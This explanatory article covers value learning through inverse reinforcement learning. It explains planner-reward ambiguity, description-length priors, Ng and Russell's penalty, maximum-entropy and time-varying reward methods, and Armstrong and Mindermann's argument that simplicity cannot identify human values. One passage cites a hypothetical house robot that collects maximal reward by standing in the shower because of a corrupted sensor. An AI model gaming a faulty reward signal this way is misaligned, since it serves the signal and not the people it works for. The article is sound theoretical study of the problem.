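# Simplicity priors in inverse reinforcement learning and the inference of human values

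## Inferring what a person wants from what they do

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring what an agent wants from what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a programmer supplies a numerical score and a computer searches for behaviour that earns a high one. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem for machine learning in 2000. Engineers have since used these methods for tasks such as driving, where even a cooperative expert struggles to write down her goals. The methods also matter to people who work on AI safety, because a system that acts on people's behalf needs some account of what they value.

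Inferring what a person wants is difficult because many combinations of wants and errors lead to the same behaviour. A learner therefore needs a rule for choosing among them. A common one is Occam's razor, which favours the simplest explanation that fits. Researchers disagree about whether a learner can use this rule to find out what people value or only to predict what they will do.

Suppose a student has an exam in a week and spends every evening watching television. She may care little about the mark and a lot about her evenings, in which case she is doing what she wants. But she could behave the same way if she cared about the mark, planned each night to start studying the next day, and later wished she had.

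### Rewards, planners and policies

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) define the problem using a few mathematical objects. An environment consists of states (it is Tuesday, the exam is on Friday, two chapters are unread), the actions available to the agent in each state (revise, relax), and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state, including states that have never occurred. A reward function assigns a number to each pair of state and action, and represents what the agent wants.

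The planner is the map from a reward function to a policy, and it includes all of the agent's rationality, biases and errors. A perfect planner turns any reward function into the policy that earns the most reward, while a procrastinator's planner can produce one that earns less. A complete hypothesis about a person is a planner-reward pair, $(p, R)$. The pair is compatible with a policy $\pi$ if the planner outputs that policy when given the reward function, so that $p(R) = \pi$.

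Some invented numbers show how two pairs of reward and planner can produce the same policy. Suppose the effort of an evening's revision has an immediate disutility of 0.3 for the student. On the leisure reading, the better mark is worth 0.2 to her later and her planner is perfect. Since 0.2 is less than 0.3, she relaxes. On the procrastination reading, the better mark is worth 0.5, but her planner halves the value of anything delayed. That leaves 0.25, which is still less than 0.3, so she relaxes again.

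The two readings give different values for regret, which is the value lost, by the true reward function, through following one policy instead of the best one. In symbols, $\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R)(s) = V^*_R(s) - V^\pi_R(s)$, where $V$ is the total reward the agent can expect from state $s$ onwards and the star marks the best policy. The student's evening on the sofa has a regret of zero if she wants leisure and 0.2 if she is procrastinating. If software that plans her evenings protects her free time when she wanted the mark, she loses 0.2 a night; if it pushes her to revise when she wanted the free time, she loses 0.1.

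A learner could copy her policy without inferring what she wants. The copy would predict her evenings well, but it would also procrastinate as she does. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, a reward function is worth inferring when the machine must do better than the human, when it must work in a new environment, or when someone needs to understand its goal. The reward is also usually a much shorter and more robust description of a task than the policy. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of a man who smokes every day and wishes he could quit. A model may accurately predict when he will smoke and still be wrong about what he values.

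### Where the ambiguity comes from

Part of the ambiguity is only a choice of scale. Amin and Singh (2016) proved in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every possible environment. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states represent the same preferences as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so a learner can return either set without harm. A flat reward function, which gives every state the same number, makes every policy optimal, so no behaviour can rule it out. Amin and Singh therefore require a learner to succeed only with agents that prefer some states to others.

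A more serious gap appears when the learner has watched the agent in only one environment. With ten states and two actions, a policy that assigns probabilities to actions has ten free numbers, while a reward function over states and actions has twenty. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general count and shows that a learner can close this gap by assuming as many restrictions on the rewards as there are states. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes exactly what the learner cannot determine about the rewards of a noisily rational agent, meaning one that chooses better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of their value. In a fixed environment, the learner cannot detect changes to the reward of events that never happen. It also cannot detect potential shaping, which adds a bonus for leaving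 a state and subtracts the bonus attached to the state the agent is expected to reach next, so that the expected sum of these adjustments over a whole episode depends only on where the agent began.

Observing the agent in more environments closes this gap, at least if the agent is optimal. Amin and Singh imagine a grid with walls in which an agent always takes a shortest route to square x. It may value only x, or it may also value square y a little and pass through y whenever a shortest route allows. The experimenter can tell which is true by moving the walls. If the agent goes to y instead once x is at least eleven steps away and y is at most four, the experimenter learns that it values y and roughly how much.

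An experimenter who can build any environment needs only a few to infer an agent's rewards. Amin and Singh's procedure first offers the agent choices between pairs of states until it has found the best and the worst. For each remaining state, it then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent switches. For $d$ states and a precision of $\epsilon$, the number of environments grows only with $\log(d/\epsilon)$. By contrast, in their simulated mazes, where the largest reward was 10, the best method limited to one maze misjudged at least one square's reward by more than 5 on average. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) similarly shows that observing a noisily rational agent in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different rates of discounting the future,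 is enough to recover its reward up to a constant.

All of these remedies assume that the learner knows the planner. When Amin and Singh's agent stays in one state instead of moving to another, the experimenter concludes that it values the first at least as much. That follows only if the agent picks what it values most. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that every method of this kind needs a model of how the policy relates to the reward.

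Armstrong and Mindermann show that without such a model, for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns the reward into the policy. For example, a planner can ignore the reward and always output that policy. Further observation would not help, because they already assume the learner knows the policy perfectly in every state. This third ambiguity, unknown rationality, is the one that a preference for simplicity would have to resolve.

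That proof uses an absurd planner, but the problem also arises with sensible ones. *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices* (Heidhues and Strack, 2021) studies a case very close to the student's, in which a person must finish a task by a deadline and the payoff from doing it varies at random from day to day. Delay may come from present bias, an extra discount on everything that is not immediate, or from a sensible hope that the task will be easier tomorrow. Suppose the analyst knows the exact probability of finishing in each period, and that probability never falls as the deadline nears. Then, for any degree of present bias and any long-run discount rate, some distribution of payoffs reproduces those probabilities exactly. The result holds whether people foresee their own bias perfectly or not at all.

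Heidhues and Strack illustrate this with a parking fine payable within thirty days. One simulated driver has no present bias; the other multiplies all future payoffs by 0.8 and has a somewhat different spread of costs. Their chances of paying differ by less than half a percentage point on every day, and both have a chance of just over 73 per cent of paying on the last day if they have not paid by then. Heidhues and Strack also had an imaginary analyst guess the shape of the cost distribution for an agent with no bias, which corresponds to a multiplier of 1. The analyst estimated 0.82 assuming a normal distribution, 0.76 assuming a logistic one and 0.56 assuming an extreme value one. The normal and logistic models fitted the behaviour almost perfectly, even though the estimated bias came from the assumed distribution.

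The preferences a learner infers depend on which planners its model includes. Evans and colleagues simulated a diner who visited a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. A model that could explain choices by temptation assigned a probability of 0.59 to the diner preferring the café. A model without that option inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise.

### Description length and the simplicity prior

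To prefer the simplest planner-reward pair, a learner needs a measure of simplicity. The most general one is description length, also called Kolmogorov complexity: the number of bits in the shortest program that outputs an object in a given language. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, writes it as

$$K(x) = \min_p \{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\},$$

where $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$ and $U$ is the machine that runs it. A million ones in a row have a short description. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has none much shorter than itself. For a planner-reward pair, the program has to output both parts. No procedure can compute $K$ in general, only upper bounds on it, so working systems rely on stand-ins, such as a penalty that favours reward functions with zeros in most states.

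The length of an object's shortest description depends on the language used. Any Python program becomes a LISP program if one puts a Python interpreter written in LISP in front of it. The description length in LISP therefore exceeds that in Python by at most the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every object, and the same argument works in the other direction. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) calls this the invariance theorem and adds that the constant may be large, though it stops mattering for long enough strings. For a single object it can matter a great deal. *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, which tries to remove the dependence on a language, starts by observing that the probability of a single string varies drastically with the machine. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that one could design a language in which any favoured pair has the one-symbol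 description "0". Such a language is plainly rigged, but there is no agreed definition of an unrigged one, and *Solomonoff induction* (2026), a survey of the theory behind these priors, reports that many people regard the choice of machine as a main challenge for the theory.

Once a language is fixed, a simplicity prior gives a hypothesis of $K$ bits the weight $2^{-K}$, so each extra bit halves its probability. The weights add up to no more than one, as probabilities must, because in the languages used here no valid program is the beginning of another. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) presents the prior as combining Occam's razor with Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation consistent with the evidence, since long hypotheses start with little weight but never zero.

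### What data can change and what they cannot

Suppose a learner compares two hypotheses, $A$ and $B$, after observations $x_1, \ldots, x_n$. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of the probabilities that each hypothesis gave to what happened. In logarithms to base 2 the multiplication becomes a sum:

$$\log_2 \frac{P(A \mid x_{1:n})}{P(B \mid x_{1:n})} = K(B) - K(A) + \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log_2 \frac{P(x_t \mid A, x_{<t})}{P(x_t \mid B, x_{<t})}.$$

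The simpler hypothesis starts with an advantage, in bits, equal to the difference in description length. Each observation then adds or subtracts bits of evidence.

Suppose $A$ is 30 bits longer than $B$, so that it starts at odds of about one to a billion, but $A$ is right and each observation favours it by 0.02 bits on average. $A$ gains this much per evening if the student revises on seven evenings in twelve, as $A$ predicts, while $B$ predicts six. The odds are even after $30 / 0.02 = 1{,}500$ observations and about a thousand to one in favour of $A$ after 2,000, so the prior delays the correct conclusion but does not prevent it. Collecting 1,500 observations would take about four years with one student, but very little time on a website with a million users, provided one hypothesis describes them all.

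Hutter's general theorem is similar. If the true hypothesis $\mu$ is among those the learner considers, the total expected error of its predictions over the infinite future is at most $K(\mu) \ln 2$, where the error at each step is a squared distance between the predicted and true probabilities. Thirty more bits of complexity raise this bound by about 21. The choice of language also matters little here, because unlimited evidence eventually outweighs any fixed constant. But the theorem concerns prediction, and Hutter says explicitly that he does not aim to identify the true hypothesis in this setting.

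Suppose $A$ and $B$ are observationally equivalent, meaning they give the same probability to every observation the learner could make. Then every ratio in the sum is 1, every logarithm is 0, and the right-hand side stays at $K(B) - K(A)$ however large $n$ becomes. If $A$ is 20 bits shorter, the odds in its favour are $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576 to one. No observation can change these odds, so even if $B$ is right, the learner will always give it a probability below one in a million.

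Statisticians have known the general form of this for decades. Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, state that once the learner knows everything the data can settle, its beliefs about the remainder are exactly what they were at the start. As long as the prior is proper, the posterior still exists, and a probability that came entirely from the prior looks just like one that came from evidence.

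Data can still shift a learner's belief that the student is a procrastinator while her policy is uncertain, because different policies have different mixtures of explanations. If she revises every night, for example, most explanations involving procrastination become much less likely. Once the policy is known, the belief stops shifting, and the odds among the pairs compatible with that policy are the prior odds.

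In practice, the prior can also decide between two hypotheses whose predictions differ slightly. If they assign probabilities near 50% that differ by half a percentage point, about the gap between the two drivers with parking fines, each observation provides about 0.00007 bits of evidence on average. At that rate, it takes around 280,000 observations to overcome a 20-bit handicap.

The language constant is a much more serious problem here than it was for prediction. Hutter gives 100 as an example of a constant of reasonable size and allows that even $2^{30}$ might be one. Either is tolerable for prediction with endless data. But when we compare two equivalent pairs, a change of language that shifts the comparison by 40 bits turns odds of a million to one for leisure into a million to one for procrastination. The constant does not become negligible, as it does for long strings, because the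 two descriptions do not grow as we observe more evenings.

*Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) describes a more cautious practice from econometrics. The analyst puts a prior only on what the data can determine, then considers every way of dividing the weight among hypotheses that fit the data equally well. The result is a range of probabilities instead of a single one. For the student, the range is 0 to 1, which accurately reflects the uncertainty but is of little use to software that has to plan tomorrow evening.

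People sometimes say that a learner with a simplicity prior may "converge on the wrong model". When the truth is among its hypotheses, this means that the learner permanently prefers a wrong pair of planner and reward to the true one. Its predictions become as good as they can be, and its weight gathers on pairs compatible with the true policy. Among those pairs, which include degenerate ones that copy the whole policy into the planner or into the reward, it favours the shortest. (A learner whose hypotheses leave out the truth can go wrong in other ways.) Excellent predictions of the student's behaviour are therefore no sign that the learner has found what she wants. If the software that plans her evenings pushes her to revise, it stands to gain 0.2 if she is procrastinating and to lose 0.1 if she is not, so it should start pushing once the probability of procrastination passes one third.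 With a 20-bit preference for the explanation that she wants leisure, it never will, however many evenings it observes.

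## The case for preferring simple reward functions

Engineers prefer simple rewards because a short reward can explain a lot of behaviour. For an agent on a 16 by 16 grid with five possible actions, writing out the policy square by square takes about 594 bits. If the agent is always heading for one square, naming that square takes 8 bits, and a planner that knows the map can work out the rest. The 8-bit description stays correct if someone then moves a wall, while parts of the written-out policy may become wrong.

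Ng and Russell argued for preferring simple reward functions in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a line quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018). They also saw that the observed behaviour is optimal for many reward functions, including one that gives the same reward everywhere, so they needed a way to choose a useful one.

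### Ng and Russell's penalty

Suppose the learner knows the map and the agent's whole policy, and each state $i$ has a single reward $r_i$. Write $a^*$ for the action the agent takes in a state and $P_{a^*}$ for the probabilities of moving between states under its policy. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, shrinks later rewards. The values of the states then satisfy $v = r + \gamma P_{a^*} v$, which gives $v = (I - \gamma P_{a^*})^{-1} r$. As Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, set it out, Ng and Russell's program looks for the rewards that solve

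$$\max_r \; \sum_i \min_{a \neq a^*} (p_{i,a^*} - p_{i,a})^\top v \; - \; \lambda \sum_i |r_i|$$

$$\text{subject to } (p_{i,a^*} - p_{i,a})^\top v \ge 0 \text{ for all } i, a, \quad \text{and } |r_i| \le r^{\max}.$$

The vector $p_{i,a}$ lists the probabilities of each next state after action $a$ in state $i$, so $p_{i,a}^\top v$ is the expected value of the next state. The first constraint therefore requires that no other action lead to a higher expected value than the observed one, which makes the observed policy optimal. The first term of the objective adds up the margins by which the observed action beats the next best one, so it favors an informative reward over a flat one. The second term subtracts the sum of the absolute rewards, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$ that the engineer chooses. Without the bound $r^{\max}$, scaling up the rewards could widen the margins without limit.

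A small example shows how the penalty simplifies. Three rooms stand in a row, and a person always walks right, staying put once she reaches the last room. Her only alternative in each room is to go left. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the three margins add up to $3.8\,r_3 - 1.8\,r_2 - 2\,r_1$. Each unit of reward or punishment in a room thus adds a fixed amount to the total margin and costs $\lambda$, so the program uses a room only if the gain exceeds the cost. With rewards limited to the range from −1 to 1, it returns:

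| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Left room | Middle room | Right room |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1.8 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 1.8 to 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 to 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| above 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first and third rows express the same preferences, since rescaling one and adding a constant gives the other. The second row implies that she would choose the middle room over the left one if the right one were locked, while the others imply that she would be indifferent. She has never faced that choice, so the preference inferred for her depends on the engineer's choice of $\lambda$.

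In the last row, the penalty is so large that the program attributes no wants at all. Zhu and colleagues derive a threshold above which this happens in general, and suggest searching for a weight just below it, which yields the simplest reward that still attributes some wants. They tested the program on a 16 by 16 grid in which one move in ten went in a random direction. Given the optimal policy, the program recovered rewards with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the true ones, where random rewards would score about 0. The best policy for the recovered rewards matched the true one in 94% of squares. The calculation took 1.65 seconds. Because the problem is convex, two laboratories that analyse the same data will not get stuck at different local optima. Zhu and colleagues think this matters in psychology and neuroscience, where later experiments may depend on the inferred reward.

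Most real problems have far too many states to give each its own reward value. The usual solution, also from Ng and Russell, is to write the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as a car's speed or its distance from the kerb, and to learn only the weights. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) still relies on their argument that linear rewards keep the computation feasible and that the features can capture any nonlinearity. It adds that people can understand the resulting reward. But the engineer's choice of features largely determines what counts as simple. For example, "dislikes revising when tired" takes one term if tiredness is a feature, but may take dozens if it is not.

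### Priors over rewards and maximum entropy

Ng and Russell's program returns a single reward. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead combine prior knowledge with the expert's actions to get a probability for every reward function. In symbols, the posterior is

$$P(r \mid D) \propto P(r) \prod_t P(a_t \mid s_t, r),$$

where $D$ is the record of states and actions and the product is the probability of those actions for an agent that wants $r$. Ramachandran and Amir report strong improvements over earlier heuristic methods. A distribution also tells the engineer how sure the learner is, which a single best answer does not.

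Ng and Russell's penalty corresponds to a Laplace prior, in which $P(r)$ is proportional to $\exp(-\sum_i |r_i| / b)$. The logarithm of this prior is $-\frac{1}{b}\sum_i |r_i|$ plus a constant, so the most probable reward function is the one that best balances fit against a penalty with $\lambda = 1/b$. The description-length prior penalizes the number of bits needed to describe the reward function instead of the size of its rewards. The two priors can disagree, since a reward of 1,000 in one state is large but takes few bits to describe.

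If the planner is noisily rational, the size of the rewards also affects how consistently the agent picks the better option. When one option is worth 2 more than another, the agent picks it 88% of the time, and halving the rewards lowers this to 73%. A prior that favours small rewards therefore also favours erratic behaviour, unless the engineer estimates the amount of noise separately.

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, addresses ambiguity differently from these methods, though it often appears alongside them. Of all the probability distributions over behaviour that match the expert's average features, it selects the one with the highest entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as the match allows. Suppose a commuter has three equally long routes home, two of which pass a café, and she passes it on 60% of evenings. Many distributions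 fit, including one where she never uses the second café route. The maximum-entropy distribution assigns 30% to each café route and 40% to the third. If we read her behaviour as noisily rational choice, the reward for passing the café is $\ln(0.3/0.4)$, or about −0.29. She seems to dislike the café slightly, because someone choosing a route at random would pass it on two evenings in three.

*Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2020) describes the result as a unique but randomised solution. The distribution over behaviour is unique, but several rewards may still produce it. *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which generalises the approach, also applies its regulariser to the learner's policy. Regularising the policy is enough to stop a flat reward from explaining all behaviour, since an agent with a flat reward and a preference for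 entropy would act at random. But it does not make the reward short. With a hundred features instead of one, nearly all would get a nonzero weight, because in any finite record almost every feature's average differs a little from what chance predicts.

Someone who wants a short reward function has to add a penalty. In the commuter's case, an absolute-value penalty of 0.07 per evening sets the café's weight to exactly zero, because she passes it only 0.067 fewer times per evening than chance predicts. This is reasonable after thirty evenings, when she has passed the café 18 times and chance predicts 20, a difference too small to infer a dislike from. After 10,000 evenings the same percentages would be strong evidence, and the penalty per evening should be almost zero. A fixed Bayesian prior shrinks the penalty per evening automatically, because its total penalty stays the same while the evidence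 accumulates.

With enough data, engineers don't need simple reward functions. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24%. Simplicity matters most when data is scarce or the learner must choose among rewards that fit the data equally well.

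### Rewards that change as rarely as possible

All these methods assume that the agent wants the same thing throughout. Zhu and colleagues tried their program on an agent that chases one target after another, as in the video game Snake. No single informative reward makes all its moves optimal, so the original program is likely to return a reward of zero everywhere. They avoided this by splitting the record at the moments when the target moved, but they had to supply those moments themselves.

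Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, infer such moments using a form of Occam's razor. Their agent acts for $T$ steps, with a reward function $r_t$ for each step, and it is noisily rational because it maximises its reward plus the entropy of its choices. Drawing on earlier work by Cao and colleagues, they write down every reward that explains such an agent's policy:

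$$r_t(s,a) = \log \pi_t(a \mid s) + \nu_t(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[\nu_{t+1}(s')].$$

Here $\nu_t(s)$ is the value of being in state $s$ at step $t$. It is zero after the last step but can otherwise be chosen freely, and each choice gives exactly one reward. In a 5 by 5 grid with five actions and 50 steps, the reward consists of 6,250 numbers. The policy places 5,000 independent constraints on them, which leaves the learner free to choose the 1,250 values of $\nu$. Shehab and colleagues use that freedom to make $r_{t+1}$ equal to $r_t$ at as many steps as possible.

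Minimising a count of this kind is usually so hard that engineers approximate it, but here a greedy algorithm solves it exactly. For any stretch of time, a set of linear equations determines whether one unchanging reward can explain the policy. The algorithm finds the longest stretch ending at the last step that passes this test, and records a switch where that stretch begins. It then uses the state values at that point as the end values for the preceding stretch, and repeats until it reaches the first step.

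Greedy methods often fail because an early choice spoils a later one. In this case, the reward chosen for a late stretch might make it impossible to explain a long stretch before it. To see why it cannot, suppose a constant reward explains the earlier stretch when the values at its end are $\bar\nu$, but the later stretch has fixed them at $V$. Let $\delta = V - \bar\nu$, and add $\delta(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\delta(s')]$ to the reward at every step of the earlier stretch. This is potential shaping, so the policy stays the same. The end values become $V$, and the reward is still constant over time. (The printed proof changes the reward only at the last step, which would itself be a switch. Making the change at every step repairs it.)

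How far back a stretch can reach therefore depends on where it ends and on the policy, but not on the rewards chosen for later stretches. Since the algorithm extends each stretch as far back as possible, each of its switches, counting back from the end, comes no later than the corresponding switch in any other valid schedule. A schedule with fewer switches would need one reward to cover a stretch that no single reward can cover.

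Shehab and colleagues tested the algorithm on ten simulated agents, each with a reward that switched five times. The algorithm found every switch when it was given the exact policy, but it needed a great many 50-step sample runs when it had to estimate the policy. In the table, a score of 1 means that the inferred stretches match the true ones perfectly, and 0 is the average score for random labelling.

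| Runs observed | Average switches found (true number: 5) | Agreement with true stretches |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.1 | 0.39 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 0.73 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 | 0.97 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 | 1.00 |

The algorithm never reported more changes in the agent's reward than there were. With too little data, it reports too few, which makes the agent's wants look steadier than they are. It needed 400 million observed actions to reach full accuracy in a world of 25 squares, far more than anyone could collect from one person. The score measures only how well the algorithm identified when the reward changed, not how well it recovered what the agent wanted.

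A second version of the method assumes that the agent has a few underlying wants whose importance changes over time. If $r_t$ is a weighted sum of the same few features at every step, the matrix with one column of rewards per step has low rank, which means a few columns can generate all the others. Shehab and colleagues look for the lowest-rank matrix that explains the policy. Rank, the number of nonzero singular values, is hard to minimise directly, so they minimise the sum of the singular values instead. Ng and Russell make a similar substitution by penalising the sum of absolute rewards instead of the number of states with nonzero reward.

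The simulated agent in this test valued two squares, home and water, in proportions that drifted over time. The method recovered both features, but only after Shehab and colleagues had aligned its answer with the true features. Assuming low rank identifies the set of all mixtures of two features, but many other pairs generate the same set, so a learner without access to the true features could not tell an agent that wants home and water from one that wants two blends of them.

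They then tested whether the learned rewards transferred to new grids, one with added barriers and one with sticky squares, where any action has an 80% chance of leaving the agent in place. The scores are log-likelihoods of the true agent's behaviour in the new grid, so scores closer to zero are better.

| What the learner carries over | Barriers | Sticky squares |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1.2495 | −1.2223 |
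| Low-rank reward | −1.2516 | −1.2438 |
| Old policy, copied | −1.2851 | −1.3021 |
| Reward from an earlier method for changing wants | −1.3546 | −1.2778 |
| Maximum-entropy reward, fixed over time | −1.3236 | −1.3279 |

The low-rank reward came close to the true one in both grids, which supports Ng and Russell's claim that rewards transfer better than policies. However, a reward needs to be roughly right to transfer well, since copying the old policy beat the maximum-entropy reward in both grids and the earlier method in one. The maximum-entropy method was unlikely to do well here because it had to describe drifting wants with a single fixed reward, even though it was given the true features.

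The method had two large advantages in these tests. Shehab and colleagues fixed the planner in advance, so the learner had an exact model of how rewards turned into behaviour and had to choose only among rewards. They also built each agent to have the kind of simplicity that the method looks for, either few switches between rewards or low rank. The agent with drifting wants had a new reward at almost every step, so it was about as complicated as an agent can be by the count of switches. The agents with five switches had six different rewards that shared no small set of features, so they were more complicated than the drifting agent by rank. Either preference could therefore mislead a learner if applied to the agent built for the other.

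### Why short hypotheses generalise

The argument for simplicity that applies most directly to people is that simple rewards can predict better from limited data. Suppose the learner observes the student from the earlier example for thirty evenings. A reward with a separate number for every combination of weekday, deadline and television schedule could fit all thirty and still be no help in predicting the next one. A simpler reward, with one number for rest and another for the mark, will get some of those evenings wrong, but it also predicts what she will do in a week with no exam.

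A standard result makes this precise. Fix a language before seeing the data, and suppose the $n$ evenings are independent draws from the same distribution. For a single hypothesis, the chance that its true error rate exceeds its observed one by more than $\epsilon$ is at most $e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$. Allow a hypothesis of $K$ bits a chance $\delta\, 2^{-K}$ of breaking its limit. These chances add up to at most $\delta$, so with probability at least $1 - \delta$, every hypothesis satisfies

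$$\text{true error} \le \text{observed error} + \sqrt{\frac{K \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

After 1,000 evenings, with $\delta$ at 5%, a 20-bit hypothesis will do at most about 9 percentage points worse on new evenings than on old ones, and a 200-bit hypothesis at most about 27 points worse. *Model Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Structural Risk Minimization* (2023) applies similar reasoning to reward functions, weighing the fit of each candidate set of features against its complexity.

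The bound holds for any language, but it is useful only if some short hypothesis fits the data well. *Statistical Linear Estimation with Penalized Estimators* (2012) states the matching condition for absolute-value penalties, which can give useful guarantees even with more parameters than observations, "provided that the true parameter vector is sparse". For the student, this means that a few of the features the engineer included must account for most of what she wants. That may well be true for a choice between revision and television, but it is harder to believe of everything a person values.

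The guarantee also covers only errors about what she does. To extend it to errors about what she wants, the engineer must already have the right planner.

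## The case that simplicity is not enough

When the engineer does not know the planner, the learner has to infer both the planner and the reward function from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring short explanations will not then reveal what a person wants. They prove that some of the shortest explanations of any behaviour are useless, and that every explanation has a counterpart of about the same length in which the person wants the exact opposite. They conjecture that the explanation most people would accept is much longer than the useless ones.

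### Every reward fits every policy

Their Theorem 1 shows that any reward function can be paired with any policy, because a planner can ignore its reward and produce that policy regardless. It also shows that every planner capable of producing the policy does so for at least one reward function. Behaviour therefore rules out no reward function, though it does rule out some combinations of planner and reward function. If the student spends the evening watching television, she does not both care a great deal about her mark and plan perfectly, but either could still be true.

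In *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, another version of the same paper, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) find a conclusion of this form in the restaurant simulations of Evans and colleagues: the agent either chose very noisily or failed to foresee its own temptation. Evans and colleagues could also infer preferences, but they considered only six planners, none of which aimed at the opposite of what the agent wanted.

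Knowing how an agent works does not necessarily tell us what it wants. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong describes a machine that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, then presses another button until the outsider flips the switch again. The machine may want to press the first button and the switch overrides that wish, it may want to press the second and the switch lets it, or the switch may change what it wants. We can defend all three readings even though we know the machine's whole algorithm, although Armstrong and Mindermann allow that the internal layout of a more elaborate algorithm might offer clues.

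They see the theorem as an instance of David Hume's claim that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without some further premise. A Bayesian learner runs into the same difficulty when it tries to calculate how probable the policy is under a given reward:

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_p P(\pi \mid R, p)\, P(p).$$

This expression has no value until someone supplies $P(p)$, the prior over planners.

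A machine that acts without such a prior can do a lot of damage. Armstrong and Mindermann take a bound on its regret from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. For any policy $\pi$ that the machine might follow from state $s$,

$$\max_{R} \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R)(s) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{2} \max_{\pi', R} \mathrm{Reg}(\pi', R)(s).$$

The left-hand side is the machine's regret if the true reward is the worst one for it. The right-hand side is half of the largest regret any policy could have under any reward. A well-chosen policy can therefore halve the worst possible regret, but no policy can reduce it further.

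The proof pairs each reward function with its negation. A policy's value under $-R$ is the negative of its value under $R$, so the best policy for $-R$ is the worst for $R$. The regret of $\pi$ under $R$ is how far its value under $R$ is below the best policy's, and its regret under $-R$ is how far that same value is above the worst policy's. The two regrets add up to the gap between best and worst, so at least one of them must be at least half the gap. Choosing the $R$ with the widest gap gives the bound.

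Suppose a machine has to order one meal for someone, and either salad is worth 1 to her and cake −1, or the reverse. If the machine orders salad, its regret could be 2. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is 1 whichever reward is hers, which is the best the bound allows. Even with years of records of her meals, the machine could not do better than the coin toss, because both rewards are compatible with all of those records.

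Everitt and colleagues proved the bound for a different problem, in which a machine observes its reward through a channel that may be faulty. Their example is a house robot that finds it gets the maximum reward by standing in the shower. Water may have short-circuited its sensor, in which case it should perhaps bake cakes instead, but the robot cannot rule out that the reward for cakes is the false one. Everitt and colleagues do not find the result surprising, since allowing every possible fault leaves no connection between the observed reward and the true one. In the human case, the person's policy corresponds to the faulty signal. A NeurIPS reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper thought the bound added little to Everitt's theorem, and advised them to emphasise their results on simplicity, which were new.

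*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a similar result without mentioning planners. It considers two possible worlds that produce the same records but in which the correct action differs. Because the records are the same, a procedure has the same chance of picking each action in both worlds. The chances of picking the two actions add up to at most one, so in at least one world the procedure must be wrong at least half the time, however long the records are. The proof applies only when the two worlds match in everything the procedure could observe, so it does not show that learning someone's preferences is impossible in general.

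Results of this type usually don't prevent learning in practice. Averaged over every conceivable data set, no learning method beats any other, but some methods work well on real data because the processes that generate it have limited complexity. A simplicity prior exploits that limited complexity and would also supply the missing $P(p)$, so it is the natural thing to try.

### Three degenerate pairs

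Armstrong and Mindermann show how to build three useless explanations from any policy $\pi$. One uses the indifferent planner, $p_\pi$, which outputs $\pi$ whatever reward it is given. This planner can therefore be paired with the zero reward, which assigns 0 to every action in every state. The pair $(p_\pi, 0)$ describes a person who wants nothing and acts only from habit.

The greedy planner, $p_g$, picks the action with the highest immediate reward in each state. Given $R_\pi$, a reward function that assigns 1 to the action $\pi$ prescribes and 0 to every other action, it follows $\pi$ exactly. Under the pair $(p_g, R_\pi)$, the person wants only to do whatever she does.

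The third pair, $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$, negates both parts of $(p_g, R_\pi)$. The anti-greedy planner $-p_g$ picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, and $-R_\pi$ gives −1 to the action $\pi$ prescribes and 0 to the rest. This pair also produces $\pi$, but it implies that the person always does what she hates most.

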